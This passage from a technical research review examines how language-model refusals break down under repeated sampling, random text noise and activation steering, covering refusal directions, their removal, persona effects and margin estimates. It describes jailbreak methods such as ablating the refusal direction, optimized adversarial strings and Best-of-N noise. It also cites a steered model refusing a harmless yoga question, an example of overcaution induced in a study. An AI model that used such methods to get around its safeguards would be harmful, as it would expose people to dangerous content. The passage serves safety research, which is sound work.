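When *b* is below 1, this density grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so many prompts have flip probabilities near zero. The fitted values of *b* for six commercial models ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. With exponents in this range, between a third and just over half of the prompts with a flip probability below a given small value are also below a tenth of that value. About the same share of those are below a hundredth of it, so the probabilities spread over several orders of magnitude.

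The share of prompts that haven't flipped follows a power law only if the flip probabilities extend down towards zero. If every prompt had the same flip probability, the share would fall exponentially. The same would happen if the probabilities were spread evenly between 1 and 5 percent, because every prompt would flip fairly soon. Llama 3 8B is an exception to the power law. All its prompts flipped within the limit on tries, and its success rate rose faster than a power law allows, as one would expect if none of its flip probabilities were extremely small.

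Schaeffer and colleagues also had to cap the distributions to fit them well. In most of their data sets, the largest probability was far below 1, around 0.01 or 0.1. Where this holds for refusal, the model refuses even the most fragile prompts on at least nine tries out of ten. Success rates can then be high after thousands of tries even though the model refuses on nearly every individual try.

The data behind the power law cover up to 10,000 tries, so they cannot distinguish a flip probability of one in a million from zero. Hughes and colleagues suggest that enough tries may eventually flip any prompt, but this assumes that the power law continues beyond the range they measured. Its exponent also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that flip probabilities vary across prompts partly because people design benchmarks to contain both easy and hard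 cases.

Another weakness of the data is that Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, so a prompt that flipped on its 50th try has only one recorded flip. Its true probability of flipping on each try could be several times higher or lower than 2 percent.

### Measuring the whole distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoided this problem by running all 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests, whether or not one had succeeded. They then modelled the flip probabilities as a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

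$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

Near zero, this has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues require, with α in place of *b*. A smaller α means that more prompts have flip probabilities near zero and that the rise with more tries is slower. (The paper's remark that a small α brings rapid growth contradicts its own formula.) The average flip probability is α/(α + β). The table gives Feng and colleagues' results for random text noise, with averages calculated from their fitted values.

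| Model | Judge | α | β | Average flip probability (%) | Prompts flipped within 1,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Trained classifier | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Prompted language model | 0.31 | 2.10 | 13 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained classifier | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted language model | 0.54 | 16.16 | 3 | 88.0 |

According to the trained classifier, a single noisy copy was almost three times as likely to flip GPT-4.1-mini as Llama 3.1 8B. Yet after 1,000 tries, more prompts had still never flipped on GPT-4.1-mini, because about 11 percent of its prompts had a flip probability below 0.1 percent, compared with about 3 percent for Llama, according to the fitted curves. Which model's refusals are more fragile therefore depends on whether one measures a typical try or the prompts that are hardest to flip.

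The choice of judge affects the results almost as much as the choice of model. Using a prompted language model as the judge instead lowered α for Llama from 0.81 to 0.54 and eliminated its higher success rate after 1,000 tries. Estimates of how many prompts lie near zero are especially sensitive to the judge, because whether such a prompt ever flipped can depend on a handful of labels.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of 12 combinations of method, model and judge. In some of the failures, too many prompts flipped almost never or almost always. For random noise, three of the four combinations in the table passed, and the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini with the prompted judge, was marginal.

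Feng and colleagues also tested strings written by a model trained to produce successful ones. On GPT-4.1-mini, the distribution of success probabilities across prompts had peaks at both ends, much like the imaginary set in which 40 percent of prompts always flip and the rest never do. These strings succeeded about 27 percent of the time on average, more often than random noise, but they flipped only 75 percent of the prompts within 1,000 tries, fewer than random noise did. This fits the earlier argument for studying refusal with random noise, which samples many weak points instead of exploiting one kind.

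A fitted distribution is also useful for prediction. The naive estimate takes the share of flips in the first 100 tries as the true flip probability, so it treats a prompt that has not flipped yet as one that never will. Across all three methods, the naive predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 12.04 points on average, compared with 1.66 for the fitted distribution. The fitted distribution's errors were larger for random noise on GPT-4.1-mini, at 3.2 points with one judge and 6.1 with the other, and both predictions were too low.

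### Flips without any noise

Some flips happen without any perturbation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 unaltered harmful prompts at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the prompts under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them across the 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

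Sampling this much is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They weaken the model's refusals by steering, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

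Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th answer, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.0001. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting to reach similar estimates. It also produced estimates far below one in a million, which are too small to check with 10,000 direct samples.

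Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases each for 309 of the prompts. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case with Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in 8 million for the original to 28 percent for the worst paraphrase. That example is extreme because it uses the highest of 25 results, and a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning. Still, a flip probability clearly applies to a particular wording, and may be very different for another wording of the same request.

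### What a small flip probability can mean

A flip probability of 0.1 percent can arise in several ways, and counting flips does not separate them.

One possible source of the wide spread in compliance rates between prompts is output sampling. Suppose the first token decides between refusal and compliance, and the refusal token's logit is ahead by 4. At temperature 1, the model then complies about 1.8 percent of the time. With a lead of 14, it complies about once in 1.2 million samples. Because the softmax is exponential, moderate differences inside the model can spread compliance probabilities over many orders of magnitude. The spread in the data therefore doesn't require equally extreme differences in how the model represents the prompts.

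Distance to a decision boundary can produce the same pattern under greedy decoding. Suppose noise shifts the relevant internal quantity by amounts that follow a bell curve. A prompt whose margin, or distance from the boundary, is twice the standard deviation of these shifts flips on 2.3 percent of tries, and one whose margin is four times the standard deviation flips on about 0.003 percent. Prompts with flip probabilities near zero would then be those whose margins are well beyond the usual size of the shifts. Finding many such prompts would count against the claim that most refusals sit right beside the boundary, though whether internal margins behave this way is a separate question.

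Judge error can also look like a small flip probability. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, then 63 percent of prompts that never flip will still show at least one apparent flip in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. More than 80 percent of Olmo's prompts drew no flagged answers, which suggests that the judge rarely flagged Olmo's refusals by mistake, but it could err more often on another model's answers. In Larsen's results, changing the judge lowered the share of unaltered prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered inconsistently from 32 to 27.3 percent.

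*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first. False positives probably do not explain the whole effect of repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its success rates for false positives and found that repeated sampling still exposed many more failures than a single try, partly because most runs contained several harmful answers.

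Experimenters can separate some of these causes by resampling the unaltered prompt, using greedy decoding and having people review the flagged answers. But even with a perfectly measured flip probability, they couldn't tell whether a refusal rarely flips because it lies far from the boundary, or because it lies close but random noise almost never pushes it in the direction that matters. Telling these apart requires measurements inside the model.

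## How is refusal represented inside the model?

To measure how far a prompt lies from the decision boundary, experimenters first need to know which internal quantity separates refusal from compliance. Arditi and colleagues looked for one by comparing averages. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer *l* and token position *i*, they subtracted the mean for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones:

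$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Researchers call this vector the difference in means. In a model with two numbers per token, if harmful instructions averaged (4, 1) and harmless ones averaged (1, 1), the difference would be (3, 0). The vector points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

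The method gives one candidate vector for every pairing of layer and position, and choosing among them requires a quick measure of refusal. Each model family opens its refusals with one or two stock tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the answer and converted the total to log-odds:

$$m = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

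When *m* is positive, the model will probably open with a refusal. The researchers considered only vectors that made *m* positive when added on harmless instructions and hardly changed the output on those instructions when removed. Of these, they kept the vector whose removal lowered *m* the most on 32 further harmful instructions. They ignored the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might merely stop the model from writing "I".

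### Removing and adding the direction

In Llama 3 8B, removing the chosen direction lowered the average *m* on harmful instructions to −9.7, a refusal probability of about 1 in 17,000. Adding the vector raised the average on harmless instructions to 7.7, a refusal probability of more than 99.9 percent. Adding the vector worked much less well in Llama 3 70B, where the average reached only 0.1, or roughly even odds of refusal.

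Complete answers followed the same pattern. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions, and removing the direction at every layer and position largely stopped these refusals. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction changed scores on general benchmarks by less than 1 percent on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores fell in every model.

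Arditi and colleagues conclude that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results for Llama 2 weaken the claim that it is necessary. They removed the direction by editing the models' weights, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of the requests and Llama 2 70B to 62.9 percent. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, the rates were 22.6 and 4.4 percent. Qwen 7B's rate stayed between 74.8 and 79.2 percent with no system prompt, with its own and with Llama 2's. In Llama 2, the system prompt apparently prevents harmful answers in a way that does not depend on the removed direction.

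The direction also helps explain why an optimized string can end a refusal in Qwen 1.8B when random strings of the same length leave the refusal signal high. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction at the last token. These heads normally attend to the instruction. When the optimized string followed it, they attended to the string instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. Random strings drew away far less of their attention. This evidence comes from one optimized string and one small model. If other models work the same way, it would explain why Vega and colleagues found that random strings at the end of a request overturned fewer refusals than scattered typos did, since typos change the instruction the heads attend to and a string at the end leaves it intact.

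### Recognizing harm and refusing

The harmful instructions in these experiments were also the ones the models refused, so the difference in means cannot show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues leave its meaning open.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by also studying harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the activations for these cases with the average activations for refused harmful instructions and for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful instruction lay closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, the activations grouped by whether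 the model refused, so the same instruction lay closer to the accepted harmless ones.

This pattern could also arise if the model changes its judgment of harm between the two positions, in which case the second grouping would still reflect harmfulness. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took a separate direction from each position and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a given prompt could cause harm. For a harmless prompt, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

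The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result with harmful prompts, where adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", so the model denied that a harmful prompt could cause harm. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The direction seems to promote words of refusal, whatever the question.

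Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, but still more similar than two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Zhao and colleagues took the two directions at different tokens, which may explain some of the difference between them.

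Models seem to learn to recognize harmful requests and to refuse them at different stages of training. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a linear classifier can detect harmful intent from the activations of 12 models, including base models and models with the refusal direction removed. A model can therefore recognize harm without refusing.

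A model's judgments of harm and its refusals can also diverge by topic. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction for each of 11 risk categories, removed the part it shared with a general harmfulness direction, and added the remainder to the activations for harmless instructions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but led it to refuse only 1 percent of the instructions. The remainder for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by only 5.1 points, but led the model to refuse 7.1 percent.

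*HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions.

### One direction or several?

The difference in means always yields one vector per layer and position, so it cannot show whether other vectors would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead used gradients to search for refusal directions. They looked for vectors that induced refusal when added and, when removed, ended refusal without changing answers to harmless instructions.

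They found whole regions of such vectors. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions, the region consists of every combination with no negative weights:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{0\}$$

A cone built from two perpendicular directions is the quarter of the plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 vectors from each cone and tested their effect on refusal. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective vectors became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

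Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also expressed the other less strongly. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if removing one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer, and the same holds the other way round:

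$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\big),\qquad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu\big)$$

Wollschläger and colleagues trained for this condition and still found several directions that ended refusals much more often than random vectors did. Each additional direction had a smaller effect, but removing several at once ended more refusals than removing one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. An optimized string in the prompt could also suppress one of these directions, so they also play a role in activations that text can produce. The researchers caution that training all the directions on the same target answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

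Removing any one of several directions can end refusal even if the model has only one decision boundary. Suppose that a model refuses whenever the two numbers in an activation add up to more than 4, and that a prompt's activation is (3, 3). Setting either number to zero lowers the sum to 3 and ends the refusal. The two directions are perpendicular, and removing one leaves the other unchanged, but both removals cross the same boundary, the line where the numbers add up to 4.

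Work on other kinds of refusal also suggests that different directions lead to a shared mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of noncompliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

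Removing directions showed the differences between them more clearly than adding them did. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused 30 to 50 percent of the time in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal broadly. Adding a vector can therefore make refusal look simpler than it is.

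Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how adding a refusal vector changes a model's output. In three models, about 10 percent of the connections reproduced 85 percent of the vector's effect. In two of the models, they compared refusal vectors from three different methods. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and one vector's set could carry another's effect. A random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent of the effect.

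Cheng and colleagues also held every attention score at its unsteered value, so that the added vector could not change which tokens the heads attended to. This reduced the vector's effect by only 8.83 percent, so steering works mainly by changing the information that attention passes on. The optimized string that Arditi and colleagues studied instead drew the heads' attention away from the instruction. Noise in the text and noise in the activations may therefore disrupt refusal in different ways, even if both lead the model to comply.

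Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that individual decisions to refuse can be read from the activations of small Qwen models, but are represented across many dimensions.

### The influence of persona

Whether a model refuses also depends on the persona it has taken on. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona from prompts that told the model to be compliant or to be the opposite. Adding this direction while the model processed 313 harmful prompts lowered the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

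Many of the lost refusals did not become useful answers. In Llama, 56.2 percent of the responses were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive, and 42.2 percent were compliant. Llama's persona and refusal directions had a cosine of −0.18. Zhong and Li take this to rule out simple cancellation, but a vector at that angle still moves the activation against the refusal direction by 18 percent of the vector's length, which can be a large shift if the vector is long.

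Zhong and Li have stronger evidence about where the persona acts. Removing the persona component two layers after they had added it restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9 percent, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6 percent. (Removing the component at the layer where they added it gave 96.8 percent, but this mostly undoes the change.) Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not bring refusals back, but adding it at later layers raised Llama's refusal rate to as much as 65.5 percent. They conclude that the model still computes refusal and that the persona determines whether the model expresses it. However, they never added a random vector that was as long as the persona vector. Because so much of the output was degenerate, the size of the disturbance may account for part of the effect.

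### How training phrases shape the geometry

Refusal may lie along so few directions because the refusals in the training data nearly all begin in the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works through the mathematics. Suppose a training example has a refusal that opens with token *r*. The gradient of the loss for that token, taken with respect to the activation *h* at the last layer, is

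$$\nabla_h \ell = -w_r + Wp$$

Here $w_r$ is the vector the model uses to score token *r*, and $Wp$ is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal opens with "I", every example moves the activation in nearly the same direction.

Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which divides the total squared size of a matrix by its squared size along its strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and 3 if they spread equally over three perpendicular directions. For the opening tokens of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the activations for 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3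 after the average activation for harmless prompts was subtracted.

To test whether the opening words cause this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies differed only in how many distinct opening tokens their training refusals had, from 1 to 16. Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the time. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means stopped fewer refusals.

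The experiment used one small model that could already refuse, so it cannot establish how much of the geometry in larger models comes from stock phrases. Earlier checkpoints are consistent with that explanation, though. Before any training on example answers, the model rarely refused and had no direction whose removal made a difference, but it had one after that training. If base models recognize harm but lack a working refusal direction, refusal training probably links that recognition to a small set of opening words.

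### When the model commits

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that the rest tends to follow from them. For a chat model without a chain of thought, the log-odds *m* of a refusal opening therefore conveniently summarizes the decision. It also measures how far a prompt is from the boundary between refusing and complying, in a unit that experimenters can read directly from the output. A prompt with an *m* of 0.5 is close to that boundary, whatever its distance in activation space.

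Under greedy decoding, the answer changes only approximately where *m* equals 0. Suppose "I" has a probability of 40 percent, and "Sure" and "Here" have 30 percent each. Then *m* is negative, but the model still picks "I" because no single alternative is more likely. If noise shifts 11 points of probability from "Here" to "Sure", the model will open with "Sure", which can determine the rest of the answer, even though the total probability of refusal has not changed.

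The opening of a response does not always show whether the model refuses. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, an altered Qwen 72B begins with a refusal and then complies. A response that begins with "I" can also be an offer of help.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much the chain of thought contributes to refusal in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful instructions that the model normally refused, and steered its activations against refusal. When they kept the original chain of thought fixed, the steered model complied with 39 to 43 percent of the instructions, depending on where they had extracted the steering direction. It complied with 70 percent when they removed the chain, and 94 percent when it wrote a new chain under steering. When they inserted these new chains without steering, the model complied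 with 48 percent.

The chain of thought can therefore help keep the model refusing when its activations are changed, and an altered chain alone can make the model comply about half the time. The difference between 39 and 94 percent best measures the chain's influence, because both conditions include a chain and use the same steering direction. The 70 percent is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not report how often the model complies with neither a chain nor steering. They also studied only one model, and their automatic classifier for labeling answers agreed with human labels on 86 percent of a small sample.

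These results are compatible with Ri and colleagues' finding that the activation at the first thinking token already predicts most outcomes. The model's state after reading the prompt may influence how the chain of thought begins, and the chain may then reinforce the predicted outcome as it grows.

### What each picture predicts for random noise

Suppose first that a single direction controls refusal and that noise is equally likely to point in any direction. As in the earlier toy case, the noise should rarely push a prompt across the boundary, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions its component along any one direction is typically only 1/64 of its length. That component would also be positive as often as negative, so the noise should turn harmless prompts near the boundary into refusals about as often as it turns equally close harmful prompts into compliance. If typos mostly flip prompts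 towards compliance, the noise they add must favour some directions over others.

With several directions, the prediction depends on how they combine. Suppose there are five, and noise has an independent 1 percent chance of suppressing each. If the model refuses only while all five are active, suppressing any one ends the refusal, and the flip probability is $1-0.99^5$, or about 5 percent. If any one of them can sustain the refusal, noise must suppress all five, and the probability is $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion. The results of Wollschläger and colleagues fall between these extremes, since removing one direction ended some refusals and removing more ended others. That would fit a model that adds the directions' contributions, as in the example of the prompt at (3, 3). Such a model has a flat boundary, so noise without a preferred direction is no more likely to cross it than if there were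 only one refusal direction.

Noise can also affect refusal without initially pointing along the refusal direction. Park and colleagues found that adding a vector perpendicular to the general harmfulness direction at one layer usually increased the harmfulness signal in later layers. Random perpendicular vectors had a smaller effect than most category-specific ones. Later layers can therefore turn a seemingly unrelated perturbation into a stronger harmfulness signal, but the size of the effect depends on the perturbation's direction.

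If models detect harm and refuse in separate stages, noise could cause a flip at either one, and the activations should show which. A typo that hides a key word should lower the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, and the refusal signal would then fall because the model had not detected the harm. A disturbance at the formatting tokens could lower only the refusal signal, so that the model complies with a request it has detected as harmful. The two flips could look identical in the output, but a training method that protects against one might not help with the other.

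If the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses, most flipped answers should differ from the original refusal at the first word, and prompts with a small positive *m* should flip most often. Training a model to return to a refusal after a compliant opening should then reduce harmful answers, even if noise changes the first word as often as before.

Yang and colleagues' method suggests a direct test for reasoning models, which is to add noise to the prompt but insert the chain of thought that the model wrote for the clean version. If the flips between refusing and complying mostly disappear, the noise had been acting through the chain of thought.

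## What does the theory of adversarial examples predict for random noise?

In the earlier toy case, random noise almost never pushed a prompt across a flat boundary in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The theory of adversarial examples, developed mostly for image classifiers, makes this precise by relating a prompt's flip probability to its margin.

By Pythagoras, the squared components of a vector of length *R* along *d* perpendicular directions add up to *R*². If the vector is random with no preferred direction, each squared component averages *R*²/*d*, so the component along any fixed direction is typically about *R*/√*d* in size. If a flat boundary lies at distance *D* from the prompt, the shortest change that reaches it points straight at it and has length *D*. A random vector of length *R* typically moves the prompt only about *R*/√*d* toward or away from the boundary, so one that points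 toward it needs a length of about √*d* times *D* to reach it. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 64 times *D*. Half of all random vectors point away from the boundary and never cross it, whatever their length.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that this √*d* ratio holds for linear classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise even at points very close to its boundary. The researchers also studied an intermediate case, in which they picked *m* random directions and searched for the smallest change within them that crosses the boundary. The length needed is then about √(*d*/*m*) margins, or about 10 margins when *m* is 1 percent of *d*.

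Their result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small. They define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary where it bends most sharply. For noise in a single random direction, the condition is

$$\kappa D \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta\, d}$$

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the required certainty. The radius must therefore be at least 5*d* margins. The factor *d* appears because random noise moves the prompt mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance *R*, a boundary of radius ρ bends by about *R*²/2ρ. With *R* at √*d* margins, the bend stays small compared with the margin only if ρ is much larger than *dD*/2. A boundary that curves around the prompt is easier for random noise to reach than a flat one, and a boundary that curves away is harder. The estimates matched measurements on image networks closely, which suggests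 that those networks have fairly flat boundaries near real images. Refusal boundaries may be different.

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to work backwards from errors under noise to the distance of the boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent bell-curve amount with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Its total length is close to σ√*d*, but its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of only σ. The noise crosses a flat boundary when the component towards it exceeds *D*, which happens with probability Φ(−*D*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *t*. Setting this equal to the observed error rate μ gives

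$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a linear classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the copies of an input made by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, its decision boundary is 0.23 from that input. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the input in three dimensions, which is closer than the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, it is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

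If a classifier gets some noisy copies of an input wrong, there are also errors close to the original input. The noisy copies lie close to a sphere centred on the original, and the decision boundary separates the copies that the classifier gets wrong from the rest. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a flat boundary that cuts off even 1 percent of the surface has to pass very close to the centre, where the original input is.

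Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image networks. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 percent error rate, then used a gradient search to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, but some predictions were far off. For one image, the formula put the boundary at 0.081, but the search found an error at 0.159. For another, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 based on one kind of error under noise, but the search found a different kind of error at 0.024.

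A related guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of noisy copies (below one half) are errors, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The clean original could be farther away.

### What a 4.6 percent flip rate would imply

Korznikov and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4.6 percent of harmful requests when they added random vectors 0.75 times as long as its average activation. Taking the activation's length as the unit, σ is 0.75/64, or 0.0117, and Φ⁻¹(0.046) is −1.685. The formula then gives

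$$D = 0.0117 \times 1.685 \approx 0.020$$

With a single linear readout, the margin would be about 2 percent of the activation's length, and the noise was about 38 times as long as that margin. The experiment added the same vector at nearly every token, so the margin is the shortest shift that would flip the model's decision if applied to all those tokens together. Changing one token alone might require a larger shift.

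The estimated margin of 2 percent of the activation's length corresponds to a rotation of about 1.1 degrees. David and colleagues measured an average angle of 34.6 degrees between different prompts in the same model, which corresponds to a distance of about 59 percent of the activation's length. The margin is far smaller than that distance, but most of the difference between two prompts has nothing to do with refusal.

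A better comparison would use the distance between refused and accepted prompts. If the boundary is halfway between the harmful and harmless averages, its distance from each is half the length of the difference-in-means vector from Arditi and colleagues. That distance, divided by the length of the activation, would be directly comparable with the 2 percent.

Other published separations are measured in standard deviations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that harmful requests and their harmless counterparts are 5.01 standard deviations apart along a harmfulness direction in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. If a boundary lay halfway, a typical harmful request would be 2.5 standard deviations from it. That distance would equal 2 percent of the activation's length only if one standard deviation were 0.8 percent of that length. A random vector as long as the activation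 would have a component of about 1.6 percent of its length along any given direction in 4,096 dimensions. Real activations probably vary more than that along directions that separate refusals, so the typical harmful request is probably farther than 2 percent from the halfway point. But the harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction, so a wide separation in harmfulness does not guarantee a wide margin for refusal.

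*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides another rough comparison, using refusals of questions the model can't answer. Kazei pushed the activations of Qwen3 1.7B along three different refusal directions. Pushes no longer than the activation itself turned most invented answers into refusal openings. This puts an upper limit on the margin of about 50 times the estimate, which is consistent with the estimate but doesn't support it.

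Removing random directions is a weak test of the theory. Removing ten of them in 4,096 dimensions moves an activation by about 5 percent of its length, but typically by less than 0.1 percent along the refusal direction, which should be far too little to cross a 2 percent margin. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, it raised compliance from 22 to 45 percent. Margins may be much smaller in that model, or small effects may build up across layers.

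### Do all prompts share one margin?

Prompts clearly do not all have the same margin. In the experiment that produced the 4.6 percent figure, Llama's compliance ranged from 13 percent for requests about fraud and deception to 0.1 percent for those about economic harm. If we treat each category as a single prompt, the formula gives a margin of 1.3 percent of the activation's length for fraud and deception and 3.6 percent for economic harm. Less than a threefold increase in margin is enough to lower the flip rate 130-fold, because the bell curve falls off so steeply.

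The same steepness makes an average flip rate a poor guide to the typical margin. Suppose a tenth of the prompts flipped on 46 percent of tries and the rest almost never did. The average would still be 4.6 percent, but that tenth would have margins of about 0.1 percent and the rest would have margins above 3.6 percent, so no prompt would be near the 2 percent that the average suggests. Margins also differ among harmless prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that the ones models wrongly refuse tend to lie near the border between harmless and harmful prompts in activation space. The formula is therefore reliable only when applied to each prompt separately.

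### Is the readout linear?

If all prompts shared one flat boundary, any vector that flipped a prompt with a large margin would also flip every prompt with a smaller one. The share of vectors that flip at least one prompt would then equal the flip probability of the most fragile prompt, which cannot exceed one half for noise with no preferred direction. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts, each with its own direction. Of these, 817 flipped at least one of 100 harmful prompts, but the most effective one flipped only 35. The limit of one half is not strict for features, which might favour one side of the boundary. But a feature that flipped a prompt in one category was often hardly more likely than average to flip a prompt in another. A boundary that is roughly flat near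 each prompt but faces different ways for different prompts could explain this more easily than one shared direction.

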